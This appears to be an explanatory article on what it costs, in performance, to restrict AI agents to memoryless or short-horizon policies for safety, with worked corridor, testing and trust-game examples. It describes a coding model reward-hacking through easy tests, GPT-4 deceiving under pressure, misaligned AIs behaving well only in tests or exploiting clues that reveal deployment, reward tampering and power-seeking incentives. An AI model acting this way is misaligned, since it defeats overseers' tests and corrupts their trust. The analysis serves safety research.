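# What It Costs to Restrict Agents to Memoryless or Short-Sighted Policies for Safety

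## Agents, policies and the three restrictions

In decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards), an agent is anything that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and picks an action. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent picks, given the information it has. Most of the theory is about finding the best possible policy. A smaller literature is about finding the best policy of a limited kind, such as one that keeps no record of the past or one chosen by considering only the next reward.

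Such limits can make a good policy easier to find, but overseers of AI systems are interested in them for safety. An agent with no record of the past and no stake in later steps should be easier to check, and should have less to gain from setting something up now to benefit from it later. The limits may also make the agent worse at its job, with no loss in some tasks and a large loss in others.

### A robot in a corridor

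Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. A robot has two actions, EAST and WEST. Each moves it one cell in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and one cell in the opposite direction otherwise. If the robot hits an end wall, it stays where it is. The *state* is the cell the robot occupies. The robot does not see the state and gets only an *observation*, either "goal" or "not goal", so cells 1, 2 and 4 look the same. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the run, and that every other step gives no reward.

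If the robot could read its cell number off the wall, the corridor would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the expected reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the robot would gain nothing from memory. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) recalls the standard result that an MDP of unlimited length always has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises. In the corridor, that policy is to go EAST in cells 1 and 2 and WEST in cell 4.

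The robot as described faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. An MDP is the special case in which each observation identifies the state.

To compare policies, we also need a way to add up rewards over time. One way is to count only the rewards within a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. The other is to let the run go on for ever and multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues give γ a concrete interpretation. The discounted total equals the undiscounted total the agent can expect if its run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. A reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and not at all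 when γ = 0.

### What the robot should believe

A robot that cannot see which cell it is in can still work out where it probably is. Its *belief state* is the probability it should assign to each cell, given everything it has seen and done. Suppose it starts with no idea which of the three ordinary cells it is in, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It tries to move EAST and does not see the goal.

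The update has two stages. The robot first pushes its belief through the motion:

- It is in cell 1 if it began in cell 1 or 2 and the motor slipped: 0.033 + 0.033 = 0.067.
- It is in cell 2 if it began in cell 1 and moved as intended: 0.300.
- It is in cell 3 if it began in cell 2 and moved as intended, or began in cell 4 and slipped: 0.300 + 0.033 = 0.333.
- It is in cell 4 if it began there and pushed against the wall: 0.300.

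The robot then uses its observation that the goal is not in sight to rule out cell 3. The other three probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing each by that total gives the new belief, (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). A second EAST with no goal in sight gives (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the robot should now strongly suspect that it is stuck at the east end.

In general, after action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

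b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where T gives the chance of each move, O the chance of each observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Once the robot has this list, the rest of its history adds nothing to its knowledge of where it is. A policy that acts on the belief state can therefore do as well as one that consults the full record, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose "states" are beliefs. The catch is that computing the belief takes a correct model of the world and somewhere to keep the running result.

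### Memory, randomness and foresight

Memory can be restricted to different degrees. A *history-dependent* policy may use every past observation and action. A *finite-memory* policy might keep only the last few observations and actions, or it might be a *finite-state controller*, which has a fixed number of memory states and moves among them at each step based on what it has just seen and done. A *memoryless* (or reactive) policy uses only the current observation. Game theorists study the same restriction under the name *imperfect recall*. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines a player as having imperfect recall if it can reach situations that it cannot tell apart even though it saw or did different things on the way to them.

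Müller and Montúfar point out that a finite-memory policy is equivalent to a memoryless one acting in a world with an external memory attached. So an agent with no internal memory is not memoryless in any sense an overseer would care about if it can leave marks in its surroundings and read them later.

Policies also differ in whether they can use randomness. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action on the same information, while a *stochastic* policy may choose its action at random. To see what randomness can do, suppose the robot's motors never slip and it has three steps to reach the goal. A robot with memory is certain to succeed if it goes WEST once, which reaches the goal from cell 4, and then EAST twice, which reaches it from any other starting cell. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has moved yet.

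In the ordinary cells, a memoryless deterministic robot must either always go EAST or always go WEST. Always going EAST succeeds from cells 1 and 2 but never from cell 4, a success rate of 2/3, while always going WEST succeeds 1/3 of the time. If the robot instead goes EAST with probability p, independently at each step, its chance of success is (1 + p + 3p² − 3p³)/3, which peaks at about 0.728 when p is close to 0.8. Randomizing helps because it occasionally moves the robot off the east wall. Kaelbling and colleagues mention the same effect in practice, where deterministic rules from observations to actions tend to get trapped in loops. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, note that an agent that remembers everything loses nothing by being deterministic.

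Foresight concerns which rewards count when an agent chooses an action. The task has a horizon, here three steps, over which the robot's performance is measured. The agent, or whoever trains it, has a separate horizon, which determines what the agent tries to achieve. This second horizon may be as long as the task, a few steps, or a single step. In one-step choice, the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is the same as setting γ = 0.

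The same work adds an important qualification for AI systems. A short horizon in training limits the planning that training instils, but the trained agent may still act coherently over long spans. For example, language models trained only to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) write coherent paragraphs. So *myopic training*, which credits an action only with rewards a short way ahead, is different from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent's own reasoning aims only at near-term results.

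The corridor shows that an agent can have memory without foresight, or foresight without memory, although losing either seems to confine it to the present moment. Take a robot that remembers everything but plans only one step ahead. At the start, EAST and WEST each have a 1/3 chance of an immediate reward, so it has no reason to prefer one. Suppose it breaks ties by going WEST. It finds no goal there, so it can work out from memory that it must be in cell 1, with the goal two cells away. It cannot use this knowledge, because neither action gives a reward on the next step. It therefore goes WEST again and stays against the wall until time runs out.

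The robot that goes EAST four times in five is the opposite case. It remembers nothing, but its 0.8 probability of going EAST comes from maximising success over the whole run. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan study this type of policy in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, where they measure success by discounted reward over an unlimited future.

### Whether the policy has a clock

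Agents are often also given the time without this being stated. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state example. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of -1 on every later step there. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last one. An agent that doesn't know the time can't do this because it must treat every moment in A alike, and in any episode longer than two steps the best it can do is never jump. Hiding the time turns the MDP into a POMDP, because the agent can't distinguish moments that differ only in the time remaining.

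Researchers disagree on whether a memoryless policy may use a clock. Singh and colleagues rule it out, arguing that knowing the elapsed time already requires memory. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, still call a policy memoryless if it can use a different rule at every step. The definition determines whether a memoryless robot can always succeed in the three-step corridor. A robot with a clock and no other memory always succeeds by going WEST on step one and EAST afterwards. It doesn't need to randomize either, and Sinha and Mahajan prove that this holds generally for policies that can vary with time. The unqualified term "memoryless" is best reserved for policies without a clock.

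### Measuring the cost

The *performance cost* of a restriction is the best value reachable without it minus the best value reachable with it, in a stated task. Besides this absolute loss, authors also report the ratio of the two values, or the loss as a percentage of the unrestricted value. For the robot with reliable motors and three steps, the figures are:

| Best policy of each kind | Chance of success | Absolute loss | Ratio | Percentage gap |
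|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Memoryless with a clock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Memoryless, stochastic | 0.728 | 0.272 | 1.37 | 27% |
| Memoryless, deterministic | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.50 | 33% |

The measures can disagree badly once the payoffs change. An absolute loss depends on the units, so multiplying every reward by a hundred also multiplies the loss by a hundred. Singh and colleagues raise the size of the payoffs to prove that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Scaling the rewards doesn't change a ratio, but adding a fixed bonus does. If the robot receives an extra 10 whatever it does, the deterministic memoryless policy's ratio falls from 1.50 to 1.03, although its behaviour is no better. Berker and colleagues use a ratio called the *value of recall*, and they assume payoffs are never negative because the ratio would mean little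 otherwise.

Cohen and Parmentier report the percentage gap between a policy's value and an upper bound on the best history-dependent value, because the best value itself is usually too hard to compute. For any policy with a positive value, the reported gap is at least as large as the true one. On one standard test problem the gap is 122 per cent, which means that the best memoryless policy they found had a negative value while the bound was positive.

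The comparison should also change only one thing, so restoring an agent's memory should not also give it information it never observed. In one small game from Berker and colleagues, a forgetful player can expect a payoff of 2/3. It can expect 3/2 if it remembers everything it once knew, and 2 if it also learns the outcome of a chance event that was hidden from it. Only the increase from 2/3 to 3/2 counts as the value of recall.

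### The reward and the result

All of these measures are based on the specified reward, which may not match the intended result. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A restriction can increase the reward while worsening the intended result, or the reverse.

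A restriction only removes policies, so it cannot raise the highest measured reward available to an agent acting alone. It can do so when there are other players, because they may trust a forgetful agent more. A restriction can worsen the intended result, but it can also improve it, because the removed policies may include the ones that score well by cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them, with one reward for valid tests and another for passing. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. With one-step training, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on tests it had not written.

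## Why an overseer would restrict memory or foresight

The coding model that Farquhar and colleagues trained needed two steps to cheat, easy tests and then poor code. Neither step gets the model far without the other, since poor code fails serious tests, and a model that writes good code gains nothing from easy ones. The safety case for restricting agents generalises from examples of this kind. It makes four claims:

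1. The most worrying plans consist of steps that the agent has to link across time.
2. An agent without memory, or without a stake in later steps, cannot make the link.
3. An overseer can check single steps more easily than long plans.
4. The gain in safety is worth the loss in performance.

The fourth claim depends on the size of the loss, which varies enormously from task to task. The other three are only about what an agent could do and what its overseer could notice.

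### Plans that need a memory

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) supports the first claim with the example of deception. *Episodic memory* is an agent's record of particular events it took part in after deployment, not the general facts and skills it learned in training. An agent can deny having done anything wrong without knowing what it did, but to deceive people over a long period, it has to keep track of both what it has done and what it has told them. Memory could also let an agent work out when safety audits usually happen or what they usually contain, and then behave well only for the audits.

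The experimental evidence that DeChant cites is thin. In a simulation that pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal, the model used strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. A model can use a scratchpad to reason as well as to keep notes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of extra reasoning.

Some harmful acts also take only a single step. An agent with access to a company's payment system could empty an account in one action, and neither a wiped memory nor a short horizon would prevent this if the action were rewarded immediately. The first claim is therefore plausible for long deceptions and slow accumulation of influence, but it doesn't cover single-step accidents and attacks, which an overseer has to prevent by other means.

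The second claim is incomplete for memory, because an agent doesn't need to remember an earlier step if it can see the result. The coding model could read its own easy tests when it wrote its program. A memoryless policy could contain the rules "write easy tests when asked for tests" and "write whatever passes when the tests are easy", and a reward for the whole run would reinforce both. The memoryless robot that goes EAST four times in five is a harmless example of the same thing. Wiping an agent's memory blocks only plans whose earlier steps leave no trace that the agent can read later.

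### Who holds the record

DeChant does not recommend building agents without memory, partly because an overseer may need a record of the agent's actions more than the agent does. As agents take on longer tasks away from human supervision, nobody will be able to watch everything they do. The record is also the starting point for explaining why an agent acted as it did. A government could inspect such records to check that a buyer was not using a civilian system for military purposes.

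Giving an agent memory carries substantial risks. A household robot's memories could let one member of the family spy on another. Memories might also make an agent's behaviour hard to predict, because nobody knows before deployment which events it will record. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks for cookies, the robot walks into the neighbour's flat because it missed the owner asking permission. Researchers have found that a few well-chosen examples in a language model's prompt can override its safety training, and DeChant suggests that recalled episodes might do the same by accident.

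DeChant proposes four design principles in response: people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, people should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be in a separate store that people can detach from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. An agent whose reward depends on its own account of its work could otherwise raise the reward by changing the account.

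These principles make memory a better target for control than most other kinds of information. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact or skill, including those its developers left out of its training data, but its own history is not online. If that history is in a detachable store, an overseer can keep it from the agent and still read it, and this one-sided restriction is the one worth considering. Relying on a detachable store probably makes the agent less capable even before anyone deletes anything. Human memories are spread across many parts of the brain, and DeChant accepts that a cleanly separable store may not support everything people do with their memories.

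### Hiding whether a task is a test

The most developed argument for making an agent forget comes from testing. An AI system that can tell a test from real work can behave well during the test and differently afterwards. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that safety testing in simulated environments relies on the agent being unable to tell the two apart. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should plan for systems that try to do so.

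Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what an overseer could gain by hiding from an AI whether it is being tested or deployed. The overseer, or *principal*, can deploy the AI or leave it unused. The AI is misaligned with probability π and otherwise aligned, and the principal cannot see which. A deployed AI takes either a good action or a bad one. The principal and an aligned AI each get G from the good action and −1 from the bad one. A misaligned AI gets −1 from the good action and R from the bad one. Everyone gets 0 if the AI stays unused. The principal cannot punish the AI or block the bad action, but it can first run N tests that present exactly the same choice.

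If the AI knows which tasks are tests, the tests can't distinguish an aligned type from a misaligned one. Both types pass all of them, and the misaligned type takes the bad action once it is deployed.

Now suppose that the principal resets the AI's memory after each test and makes the tests look just like the real task. The AI knows the rules but not how many rounds it has already played. It is in the position of a robot with neither memory nor a clock, so it has to take the good action with the same probability p every time. If the principal deploys only after N good actions out of N, a misaligned AI can expect

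p^N · [(1 − p)R − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the bracket is its average payoff once deployed. With p = 0 it never gets out of testing. With p = 1 it always gets out, but only to take the action it dislikes. Its best choice lies in between, at

p = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1).

The table shows this probability and the resulting chance of passing for an AI that gains modestly from the bad action (R = 1) and one that gains a lot (R = 9).

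| Tests | Good action, R = 1 | Passes all, R = 1 | Good action, R = 9 | Passes all, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.3% | 0.75 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.04% | 0.82 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.49 | under 0.01% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

Adding tests makes the AI behave better in each one, because any given round is less likely to be real, but it also gives the AI more chances to misbehave in a test. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, so with enough tests the principal can screen out a misaligned AI almost perfectly. The number of tests needed depends heavily on R. In an example with G = R = 1 and even odds of misalignment, a principal that deploys without testing has an expected payoff of 0. Five hidden tests raise this to about 0.499, close to the 0.5 it would get if it could see the AI's type.

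The uncertainty also makes a misaligned AI behave better after deployment, because it still can't tell that the tests are over. This can benefit the principal more than detecting misaligned AIs would. Suppose R = 9 and G = 1, and the principal promises to deploy any AI that takes the good action in slightly under 90 per cent of a long series of tests. A misaligned AI will do just enough to qualify and will still take the good action about 90 per cent of the time after deployment, which gives the principal an average of 0.8. With even odds of misalignment, the principal can expect about 0.9 overall, compared with 0.5 from identifying the misaligned AIs and rejecting them.

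That result is less attractive if the bad action is a disaster. G is the benefit of the good action divided by the harm of the bad one, and disciplining beats screening only when R is greater than 1/G. If the harm is a hundred times the benefit, R has to exceed 100.

Disciplining also requires the principal to keep its promise. Without a binding commitment, a principal that expects to profit from a misaligned AI will deploy it whatever the tests show, and an AI that anticipates this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that a principal without commitment can still achieve perfect screening, but can do no better.

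An AI might also pick up clues about whether it is in a test or in deployment. Screening still works if every clue the AI could see in deployment has at least some minimum probability of appearing in tests, but it can take much longer. If a detail is always present in deployment but appears in only 1 per cent of tests, a misaligned AI can behave perfectly whenever the detail is missing, so only about ten in a thousand tests could expose it. If the detail never appears in tests, no amount of testing will expose such an AI.

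Instead of wiping an AI's memory, a principal can randomise the number of tests, so that the AI knows how many it has taken but not whether the next task is real. This works as well as forgetting in the long run, but only if the principal can commit to it. Otherwise it achieves nothing, because the principal would sometimes have to deploy an AI it knows too little about, and would back out when the time came. The case for wiping memory is therefore strongest for overseers who cannot bind themselves to a testing policy in advance.

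*Friend or Foe* (2025) offers an alternative to detection. It assumes that a misaligned AI will lie whenever the lie is plausible enough to escape notice, and studies how a designer can limit the damage by controlling the AI's information and its discretion over decisions.

In Chen and colleagues' model, forgetting does not reduce performance, because each task is a single choice that needs no information from earlier rounds. But an assistant that spends months learning how an office works would lose that knowledge with every reset. The reset also has to be complete, which is harder for an agent that has sent emails and saved files.

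### When others trust a forgetful agent

Both the overseer and the agent may gain when the agent forgets. Berker and colleagues describe a game in which restoring one player's memory hurts both players. Alice has a small sum of money, ε, which could be 0.01. She can keep it or trust an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If Bobble defects during the trial, Alice catches it and the game ends, with Bobble getting 0 and Alice getting 2ε, which is her own money plus a small compensation. If Bobble cooperates, it receives Alice's money and faces the same choice again. Cooperating a second time gives Bobble 2 and Alice 1. Defecting and keeping the money gives Bobble 3 and Alice nothing.

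Suppose Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over. It then has to cooperate with the same probability p at both points, and if Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p².

This rises until p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. Any attempt to steal the money carries too much risk of defecting in the trial by mistake. Alice can work this out, so she trusts Bobble, and they get 2 and 1.

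With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then steal the money. Alice can work this out, so she walks away. Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and Alice's falls from 1 to ε. Because ε can be as small as we like, perfect recall can leave each player with an arbitrarily small share of their original payoff.

The result depends on how much stealing pays. If it paid 5 instead of 3, Bobble's expected payoff would be 5p − 3p², which peaks at p = 5/6. A forgetful Bobble would then steal the money about 14 per cent of the time and get caught in the trial about 17 per cent of the time. Forgetting would no longer make Bobble honest, though Alice would still do better by trusting it.

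Alice also needs to know that Bobble forgets. A person can't prove that they have forgotten something, and a program could be hiding a copy. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest enforcing forgetting with *trusted execution environments*, which are sealed areas of a chip that let outsiders verify what code is running inside. One application is selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. If the buyer sends an AI agent that provably forgets what it saw unless the sale goes through, the seller can safely show the agent everything.

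Enforced forgetting slows computation, though perhaps only slightly. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7 per cent for confidential computing on one family of Nvidia chips. The protection is also imperfect, since researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by measuring timing and patterns of memory access.

### Removing the stake in later steps

A short horizon changes an agent's incentives but not its information. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 100 units k steps later. With discount factor γ, the trade is worthwhile if 100γ^k is greater than 1. The agent will wait up to 458 steps if γ is 0.99, 43 steps if it is 0.9, and 6 steps if it is 0.5. If γ is 0, it won't make the trade at all.

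Discounting alone doesn't rule out long plans, because a larger reward can make up for a longer delay. Even at γ = 0.9, a reward of 40,000 after 100 steps is worth slightly more than a reward of 1 now. A fixed horizon of ten steps prevents this, because the agent ignores any reward after step ten, however large. An overseer worried about rare plans with enormous payoffs should therefore prefer a fixed horizon to a low discount factor.

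One concern about far-sighted agents is that they may pursue money, access and continued operation whatever they ultimately want, because these are useful for many different goals. An example shows how this depends on the discount factor. An agent at a fork can go left into a room and stay there forever, or go right, spend one step in a hallway, and then stay forever in whichever of three other rooms has the highest reward. Each of the four rooms and the hallway gives a fixed reward per step, which we draw independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

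Write L for the reward in the left-hand room, H for the hallway and M for the best of the three rooms on the right. Going left is worth L/(1 − γ), and going right is worth H + γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that right is better when

(1 − γ)H + γM > L.

Because L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that this holds is just the average value of the left-hand side. H averages 1/2, and the best of three draws averages 3/4, so the chance is

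(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent that cares only about the next step goes right half the time, so it has no bias towards keeping its options open. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 goes right 72.5 per cent of the time, and this rises towards 75 per cent as γ approaches 1. With 99 rooms on the right instead of three, the limit is 99 per cent.

This calculation may not carry over to real systems, because developers don't draw rewards at random and a trained system may not find the best policy for its reward. The short-sighted agent also still goes right half the time. Myopia removes one reason for acquiring options, but it doesn't stop an agent from acquiring them when doing so brings immediate reward, as it might for a trading program rewarded for daily profit.

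### Checking one step at a time

The third claim, that single steps are easier to check, is true of steps that are visibly wrong. An overseer who sees an agent deleting a security log doesn't need to know what the agent planned to do next. But an assistant might properly open an account, request a password or copy a file, and the harm may lie only in the combination. An overseer who looks at each step separately and keeps no record will miss the combination, just as a memoryless agent would. This is another reason for the overseer to keep the log of the agent's steps, even if the agent can't see it.

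Judging whether a step is good is also much harder than judging whether it is forbidden. Suppose an agent sends an email to a client. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait and reward the agent when a favourable reply arrives. The training algorithm then assigns credit to the email. If training counts only the next reward, the overseer has to decide how good the email is before anyone has answered it. Similarly, a simple program can determine who has won a game of Go, but rating every move as it is played takes a very strong player.

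A short horizon shifts work from the agent to the overseer, because judging a single step requires forecasting its effects. An overseer that is willing to wait can instead judge a long plan by its results. Nobody can wait decades for feedback, so plans that long require some forecasting anyway. But when a task finishes within an hour, an overseer that doesn't use the result gives up valuable evidence.

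As a compromise, the overseer can let the agent finish, review everything that happened, and then rate each action separately. This helps with the email, but it also restores the agent's incentive to manipulate the overseer over several actions, which the short horizon was supposed to remove. If the agent's first nine actions persuade the overseer that the tenth produced a very good outcome, the overseer will rate all nine highly, and training will reinforce the whole sequence.

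### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

The main objection to the safety case for restricting foresight is that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. The corridor robot can show why. Suppose its motors are reliable, it can see which cell it is in, and γ = 0.9. The goal in cell 3 is still worth 1. From cell 1, going EAST is worth 0.9 because it puts the robot one move from the goal, and going WEST is worth 0.81 because it wastes a step against the wall. From cell 2, EAST is worth 1 and WEST is worth 0.81.

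An overseer could work out these numbers and give them to the robot as an immediate reward for each move. This is a simple form of *approval reward*, a rating of how useful an action looks for the future, which the overseer gives without waiting for the outcome. (MONA, the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, is also built around such ratings.) A robot that maximises only its next reward would now walk straight to the goal, exactly like one that planned the route itself, because the overseer has already looked ahead for it.

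The conversion also works in reverse. If M(s, a) is the overseer's approval of action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, the ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

makes the same actions optimal for a far-sighted agent, where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the corridor this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for going EAST in cell 1 and 1 for stepping into the goal, which are the rewards we started with.

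A simple robot could look up the approval ratings in a table. A more capable system has to predict the ratings in situations it has never seen. If the overseer rates actions by how useful they seem for the future, one good way to predict a rating is to work out what the action will lead to. A one-step reward can therefore select for long-range reasoning. Advocates and critics of myopic training largely agree on this, but they disagree about whether myopic training has other advantages that justify it.

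Advocates of short-sighted agents argue that an overseer's mistake does damage only where the overseer makes it. Suppose the overseer accidentally gives the robot 0.2 each time it bumps into the west wall. Under ordinary training with γ = 0.9, bumping for ever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is more than the goal. Even a robot in cell 2, right beside the goal, will head for the wall, since that is worth 1.8. Now suppose the overseer makes the same mistake in its approval ratings, so that going WEST in cell 1 earns 1.01 instead of 0.81. A short-sighted robot in cell 1 will stay there bumping into the wall, but one in cell 2 will still step into the goal.

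Critics reply that this assumes the overseer rates each action independently. An overseer who believed that bumping was worth 0.2, and who worked out approval by looking ahead, would give 1.8 to a robot that went WEST in cell 2. The error would spread through the ratings just as it spreads through ordinary rewards. Critics see no other way to give ratings good enough to train a highly capable agent, so they expect overseers to look ahead.

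The main dispute is over how overseers judge actions. Advocates think that people often approve or disapprove of an action through habit, rules and common sense, without calculating its results. For example, they expect that someone who saw an agent begin to seize control of a power grid to collect more berries would simply disapprove. Critics answer that the same person could also penalise the agent under ordinary training, if they were paying as much attention. Advocates accept that the approach is unlikely to work well for agents more capable than their overseers, but they hope AI assistance will keep the overseer more capable than the agent.

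Manipulation raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent writes a long policy report one page at a time and receives a rating for each page. To rate the first page well, the overseer may have to predict the pages that will follow. If the prediction is detailed enough to include a persuasive but misleading argument, that argument could influence the overseer before the agent has written it. A prediction too vague to include the argument may also be too vague for rating the first page properly. Critics conclude that any overseer good enough to train a competitive agent will be exposed to manipulation. That conclusion seems too general, since some tasks need much less detailed predictions than others, but it is a fair warning about open-ended work.

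The two kinds of training differ more clearly when an agent can tamper with its reward signal. A far-sighted agent has a reason to seek out any situation in which it could set its own reward. An agent that counts only the next reward would tamper if it could do so immediately, but it would have no reason to seek out the opportunity. Critics accept this difference but doubt that it matters much in practice. They argue that an agent is unlikely to discover by accident how to rewrite its training code, and that an agent that did so deliberately would already have dangerous intentions, which myopic training might not have prevented.

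Another proposal avoids ratings and trains the agent to copy what a trusted overseer would do. Nobody then judges the consequences of the agent's actions, so a manipulative action is rewarded only if the overseer would have taken it too. Supporters mainly want myopic cognition, meaning a system that aims only to match the overseer at each step, because such a system would have no reason to behave well in training for the sake of some later goal. But the overseer has long-term goals, so a system could match the overseer's actions either by predicting each one or by adopting those goals and planning for them. The training data might look the same in both cases.

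Finally, the training rule may not be the only pressure on an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can either grab a reward of 1 now or invest, which gives no reward now but adds 3 to its next reward. Over 100 steps, an agent that always grabs earns 100, and one that always invests earns 297. Training with γ = 0 pushes the agent towards grabbing. But suppose the developer trains ten copies this way, compares their total rewards every 100 steps, and replaces the worst copies with duplicates of the best. Any copy that happens to invest will tend to survive and be duplicated. Selection then favours the long-term behaviour that the training rule discourages, and the outcome depends on which pressure is stronger. A developer applies the same kind of selection pressure by training several versions of a model myopically and releasing whichever does best on month-long projects.

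## Memoryless policies and what forgetting costs

An overseer who wants to wipe an agent's memory needs to know how much worse the agent will perform without it. We can calculate this loss exactly in very small worlds, and it can be arbitrarily large even in a world with only two states.

### Two states that look the same

In an example from Singh and colleagues, an agent is always in one of two states, left or right, and can't tell which. Action A takes it to the right state and action B to the left, wherever it was before. The agent receives a reward of R for each step that changes its state and −R for each step that doesn't.

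Let R = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that could see the state would change sides at every step and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A memoryless deterministic agent has only two policies, always A and always B. Suppose it always chooses A. In the favourable case it starts on the left, so it earns 1 for the first move and −1 at every later step, because it is already on the right. Its total is 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts on the right, it earns −1 at every step, for a total of −10.

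An agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin at each step never gets stuck as a fixed rule does. It changes state half the time and averages 0. An agent that alternates between A and B does much better. Its first action may be wrong and score −1, but every later action changes the state, so its total is −1 + 9 = 8 at worst and 10 at best.

To alternate, the agent only has to remember its last action. A always ends on the right and B on the left, so the agent can tell where it is from its last action. If both starting states are equally likely, the agent that sees the state gets 10, the one that remembers its last action averages 9, the coin-tosser averages 0, and an agent with a fixed rule averages −9. Not seeing the state therefore lowers the agent's average by only 1. Forgetting its last action as well lowers it by a further 9 if the agent can toss a coin, and by 18 if it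 can't.

From a favourable start, an agent that can see its state earns 2γR/(1 − γ) more than one following the best fixed rule. This gap is 18 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as R rises. Possible results range from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ), and the loss is always a fraction γ of that range, here 90 per cent. The fraction is a better guide than the gap to how badly the agent is doing, and it rises as the future counts for more.

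### A bad maze and a good one

Cohen and Parmentier report that researchers have mostly dismissed memoryless policies because of examples like this one. They cite a maze from a 1994 paper by Michael Littman, in which the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

Kaelbling (1996) gives a similar warning about a robot on its way to a printer. The robot can end up in either of two halls that look the same but need different moves, and under any deterministic memoryless policy it takes an infinite number of steps on average to reach the printer. This result depends largely on the choice of measure. A policy that suits only one hall gets the robot to the printer promptly on some runs and never on the rest, and any chance of never arriving makes the average infinite. If we measured the chance of arriving instead, the policy would fail only on the runs that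 went through the wrong hall.

Littman also studied a maze in which an agent without memory can do almost as well as one that knows its position. Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, describe it as a grid of nine squares by six, with some internal walls and a goal in the top right-hand corner. The agent sees only the eight squares around it, so some places look alike. An agent that knows its position needs 404 steps in total to reach the goal once from each of the 46 possible starting squares. The best memoryless policy needs 416, which is 3 per cent more, or about a quarter of a step per trip.

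The extra steps come from places like the three squares that look the same to the agent. In the first, below the goal, the agent should go north. In the second, just to the left of the goal but behind a wall, it should go south. In the third, either direction is equally good. The best memoryless policy goes north in all three, so it is wrong only in the second, where the mistake causes a detour but doesn't trap the agent.

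### The value of recall

Berker and colleagues measure the effect of forgetting with the *value of recall*, the ratio of the best expected payoff with perfect recall to the best without it. The ratio is 1 when forgetting doesn't reduce the payoff and 2 when forgetting halves it. They prove that in single-player games, the ratio can exceed 1 only if the game involves chance or *absentmindedness*, which means arriving at the same decision point more than once in a run without being able to tell the visits apart.

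If nothing is random and no decision point comes up twice, the player can pick the best outcome in advance and write the action needed at each decision point into its policy. It never needs two different actions in what looks like the same situation, so it can follow the policy without remembering its earlier moves.

The same holds for harmful plans, such as the coding model writing easy tests and then poor code. In a predictable environment where every step looks different, forgetting doesn't hurt the agent's performance, but it gives no protection against a plan that training has put into the policy.

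#### Meeting the same decision twice

Suppose a run passes through the same decision point n times, and the best outcome requires action L on k of those visits and action R on the others. A forgetful player has to use the same probabilities every time. Its best chance of producing the right sequence comes from choosing L with probability k/n, which succeeds with probability

α = (k/n)^k · ((n − k)/n)^(n − k).

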